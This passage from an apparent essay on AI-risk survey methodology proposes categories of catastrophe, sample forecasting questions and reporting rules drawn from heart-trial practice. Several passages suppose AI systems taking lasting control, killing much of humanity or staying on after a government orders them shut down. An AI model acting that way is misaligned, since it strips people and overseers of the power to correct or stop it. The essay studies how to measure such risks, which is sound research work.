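- disempowerment by AI without mass death
- disempowerment by AI with mass death
- extinction

This list has some overlaps and gaps. If a dictator uses AI to conquer the world and kills a billion people, the future fits both "mass death" and "tyranny". If a plague kills most people and the survivors never rebuild, the future fits no category, because nobody has seized power and the survivors haven't recovered. A disaster too slow to meet the five-year threshold would count as "no catastrophe", which is a misleading label.

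Splitting tyranny in two, adding a category for collapse and renaming "no catastrophe" fixes these problems:

| Outcome | What counts |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 humans remain |
| Disempowerment by AI, with mass death | Control level 3 lasts, and there is mass death |
| Disempowerment by AI, without mass death | Control level 3 lasts |
| Human tyranny, with mass death | Control level 2 lasts, and there is mass death |
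| Human tyranny, without mass death | Control level 2 lasts |
| Mass death without recovery | Mass death, after which output per person stays below half its earlier level for 25 years |
| Mass death with recovery | Any other mass death |
| None of these | Everything else |

Each future belongs in the first row it fits, reading from the top, so no future is counted twice. "Mass death" means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, as in the XPT. A loss of control "lasts" if it begins by the survey's deadline and continues for at least 25 years or until humans die out. If the definition required 25 years in every case, an AI that took over in 2095 and killed everyone in 2110 would count as neither extinction by 2100 nor a lasting loss of control.

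Some borderline cases still need explicit rules. If a president signs every order but can't switch off the AI that writes them, the AI is in control. If 3,000 people survive in Antarctica, humanity counts as extinct on this list, as it does in the XPT, although *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls humanity extinct only if everyone dies.

Benign AI rule is harder to classify. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith treats the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, though he accepts that much less value would be lost if the AI systems went on to create a good future. In this list, such a future is disempowerment if, and only if, people can't take power back. It doesn't matter whether they gave it up willingly or live well. A respondent who thinks such a future would be wonderful can put it at level 0 for welfare.

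### Sample questions

A survey could put the list to respondents like this:

1. How likely is each of the eight outcomes by the end of 2100? Please divide 100% among them. Count deaths and losses of control only if they would not have happened without the behaviour of an AI system, whether people misused it or it acted against their wishes. Do not assume any particular pace of AI progress. You may use decimals.
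2. How likely is it that, by the end of 2040, machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people?
3. Suppose that they can. Please divide the 100% again.
4. For each outcome to which you gave at least 1%, which levels on the three scales best describe the future you had in mind? Which losses do you expect humanity to reverse within 100 years?

The second and third questions let readers work out the forecast for a world in which the assumption is false. Suppose someone gives extinction 2% overall and 4% if machines can do every task by 2040, which they think is 40% likely. If x is their probability of extinction when machines can't, then

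0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × x = 2%

so x is about 0.7%.

Answers to the first question can also be added up to approximate older surveys. The table does this for one invented respondent:

| Outcome by 2100 | Answer | XPT: extinction | XPT: mass death | ESPAI: extinction or AI control | ESPAI: any lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Disempowerment by AI, with mass death | 2% | – | 2% | 2% | 2% |
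| Disempowerment by AI, without mass death | 8% | – | – | 8% | 8% |
| Human tyranny, with mass death | 1% | – | 1% | – | 1% |
| Human tyranny, without mass death | 4% | – | – | – | 4% |
| Mass death without recovery | 1% | – | 1% | – | 1% |
| Mass death with recovery | 4% | – | 4% | – | – |
| None of these | 78% | – | – | – | – |
| Total | 100% | 2% | 10% | 12% | 18% |

The respondent could answer ESPAI's question with 12% or 18%, depending on whether they think "disempowerment" includes tyranny and collapse. They would answer 2% if they think nothing else is as bad as everyone dying. Their answers to the fourth question would help show which total is closest, because a loss they expect humanity to reverse isn't permanent.

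The match with ESPAI is also approximate because a total through 2100 leaves out later catastrophes that ESPAI would count. Analysts should add up each respondent's answers before taking the median.

### Rules for reporting the results

Surveys that publish a composite outcome should also publish each of its components, because a composite can hide differences between them. *Standardized End Point Definitions for Coronary Intervention Trials* (Garcia-Garcia, McFadden and colleagues, 2018) recommends this for heart trials. *Assessing the impact of diverse definitions of major adverse cardiac events* (Du, Jin and colleagues) re-analysed eight stent trials, none of which had found a significant difference in a composite of deaths, heart attacks, stent clots and repeat procedures. Without the repeat procedures, one trial showed significantly more harm in the treated group, mainly because that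 group had ten heart attacks compared with three in the control group.

Researchers should also say in advance which composites they will calculate and which severity weights they will use. Seven bad outcomes can form 120 composites of two or more, so someone who wants an alarming or reassuring headline could pick a composite that supports it. Some heart research has left room for this kind of selection. Lee, Tan and colleagues, in *Insights into the reporting of major adverse cardiovascular events*, reviewed 30 drug trials and found that a third didn't define their composite and 27% had constructed it afterwards.

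A new survey should keep one old question, or it will lose the link with earlier results. Garcia-Garcia and colleagues accept older definitions of a heart attack in trials for which historical comparisons are critical. For AI, the best choice is probably ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment. Half the respondents, chosen at random, could answer it while the other half answered the new list, so that neither affected the other. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points in both, the standard error of the difference between the means would be

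√(23²/500 + 23²/500) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

A gap of less than about three points could therefore be chance.

Finally, researchers should release anonymous individual answers, so readers who dislike the chosen composites can calculate their own. Saeri and colleagues have put the data from their study of 24 risks online.

### Objections and partial remedies

**More categories may inflate rare outcomes.** Seven of the eight options are bad, so someone who simply split 100% equally would give disaster 87.5%. If answers are 80% belief and 20% equal share, as in the earlier illustration of partition dependence, the invented respondent's total for the seven bad outcomes would rise from 22% to about 35%, and their answer for extinction would double:

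0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12.5% = 4.1%

Researchers can measure this effect by giving randomly chosen groups different lists. One group might see all eight outcomes, and another only "extinction", "any other catastrophe" and "none of these". If the first group gives extinction a much lower or higher probability, the list is affecting the answers. Reed and Gouda describe the same weakness in surveys that ask patients to divide points among events. Comparing lists wouldn't show which one came closest to what people believe. Respondents could also choose the most and least likely outcomes from short lists, similar to how the Dutch heart patients picked extremes, but this would give a ranking without probabilities.

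Respondents will get tired if a survey asks too many questions. ESPAI limits this by showing most questions to only 5–50% of respondents, chosen at random. AI Impacts reports that, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. A new survey could give everyone the first sample question and only a random quarter the other three. Those three questions would then have a smaller sample, and researchers couldn't check whether the remaining respondents' answers were consistent across questions. A high completion rate also doesn't show that people thought hard about their answers.

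**Estimates of tiny probabilities are unreliable.** College graduates gave far lower estimates when the XPT team changed both the examples and the answer format. A survey could separate the two effects by randomly assigning respondents to four groups, which would answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without the examples. That still wouldn't show which answers to trust. Until there is a better method, researchers could report very low answers as "below 0.1%" instead of implying that a survey can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

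The 25-year rule replaces permanence, which nobody can verify, with something that people could observe. For example, a government might order a powerful AI system to shut down, fail to enforce the order and still be unable to enforce it 25 years later. Restoring the computers wouldn't be enough if humans still couldn't overrule the AI, so Gomez and colleagues' four questions could help judges decide whether a partial recovery ends the 25-year period.

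With a 25-year threshold, a tyranny that collapsed after 30 years would still count as lasting. An AI takeover might also go unnoticed if it happened so smoothly that nobody ever tried to overrule the AI, and some answers couldn't be scored until 2125. Researchers could ask separately how likely a 25-year loss of control is to last for a thousand years, which is closer to what philosophers mean by permanent. They could compare people's answers to that question, but nobody alive today could check whether the answers were right.
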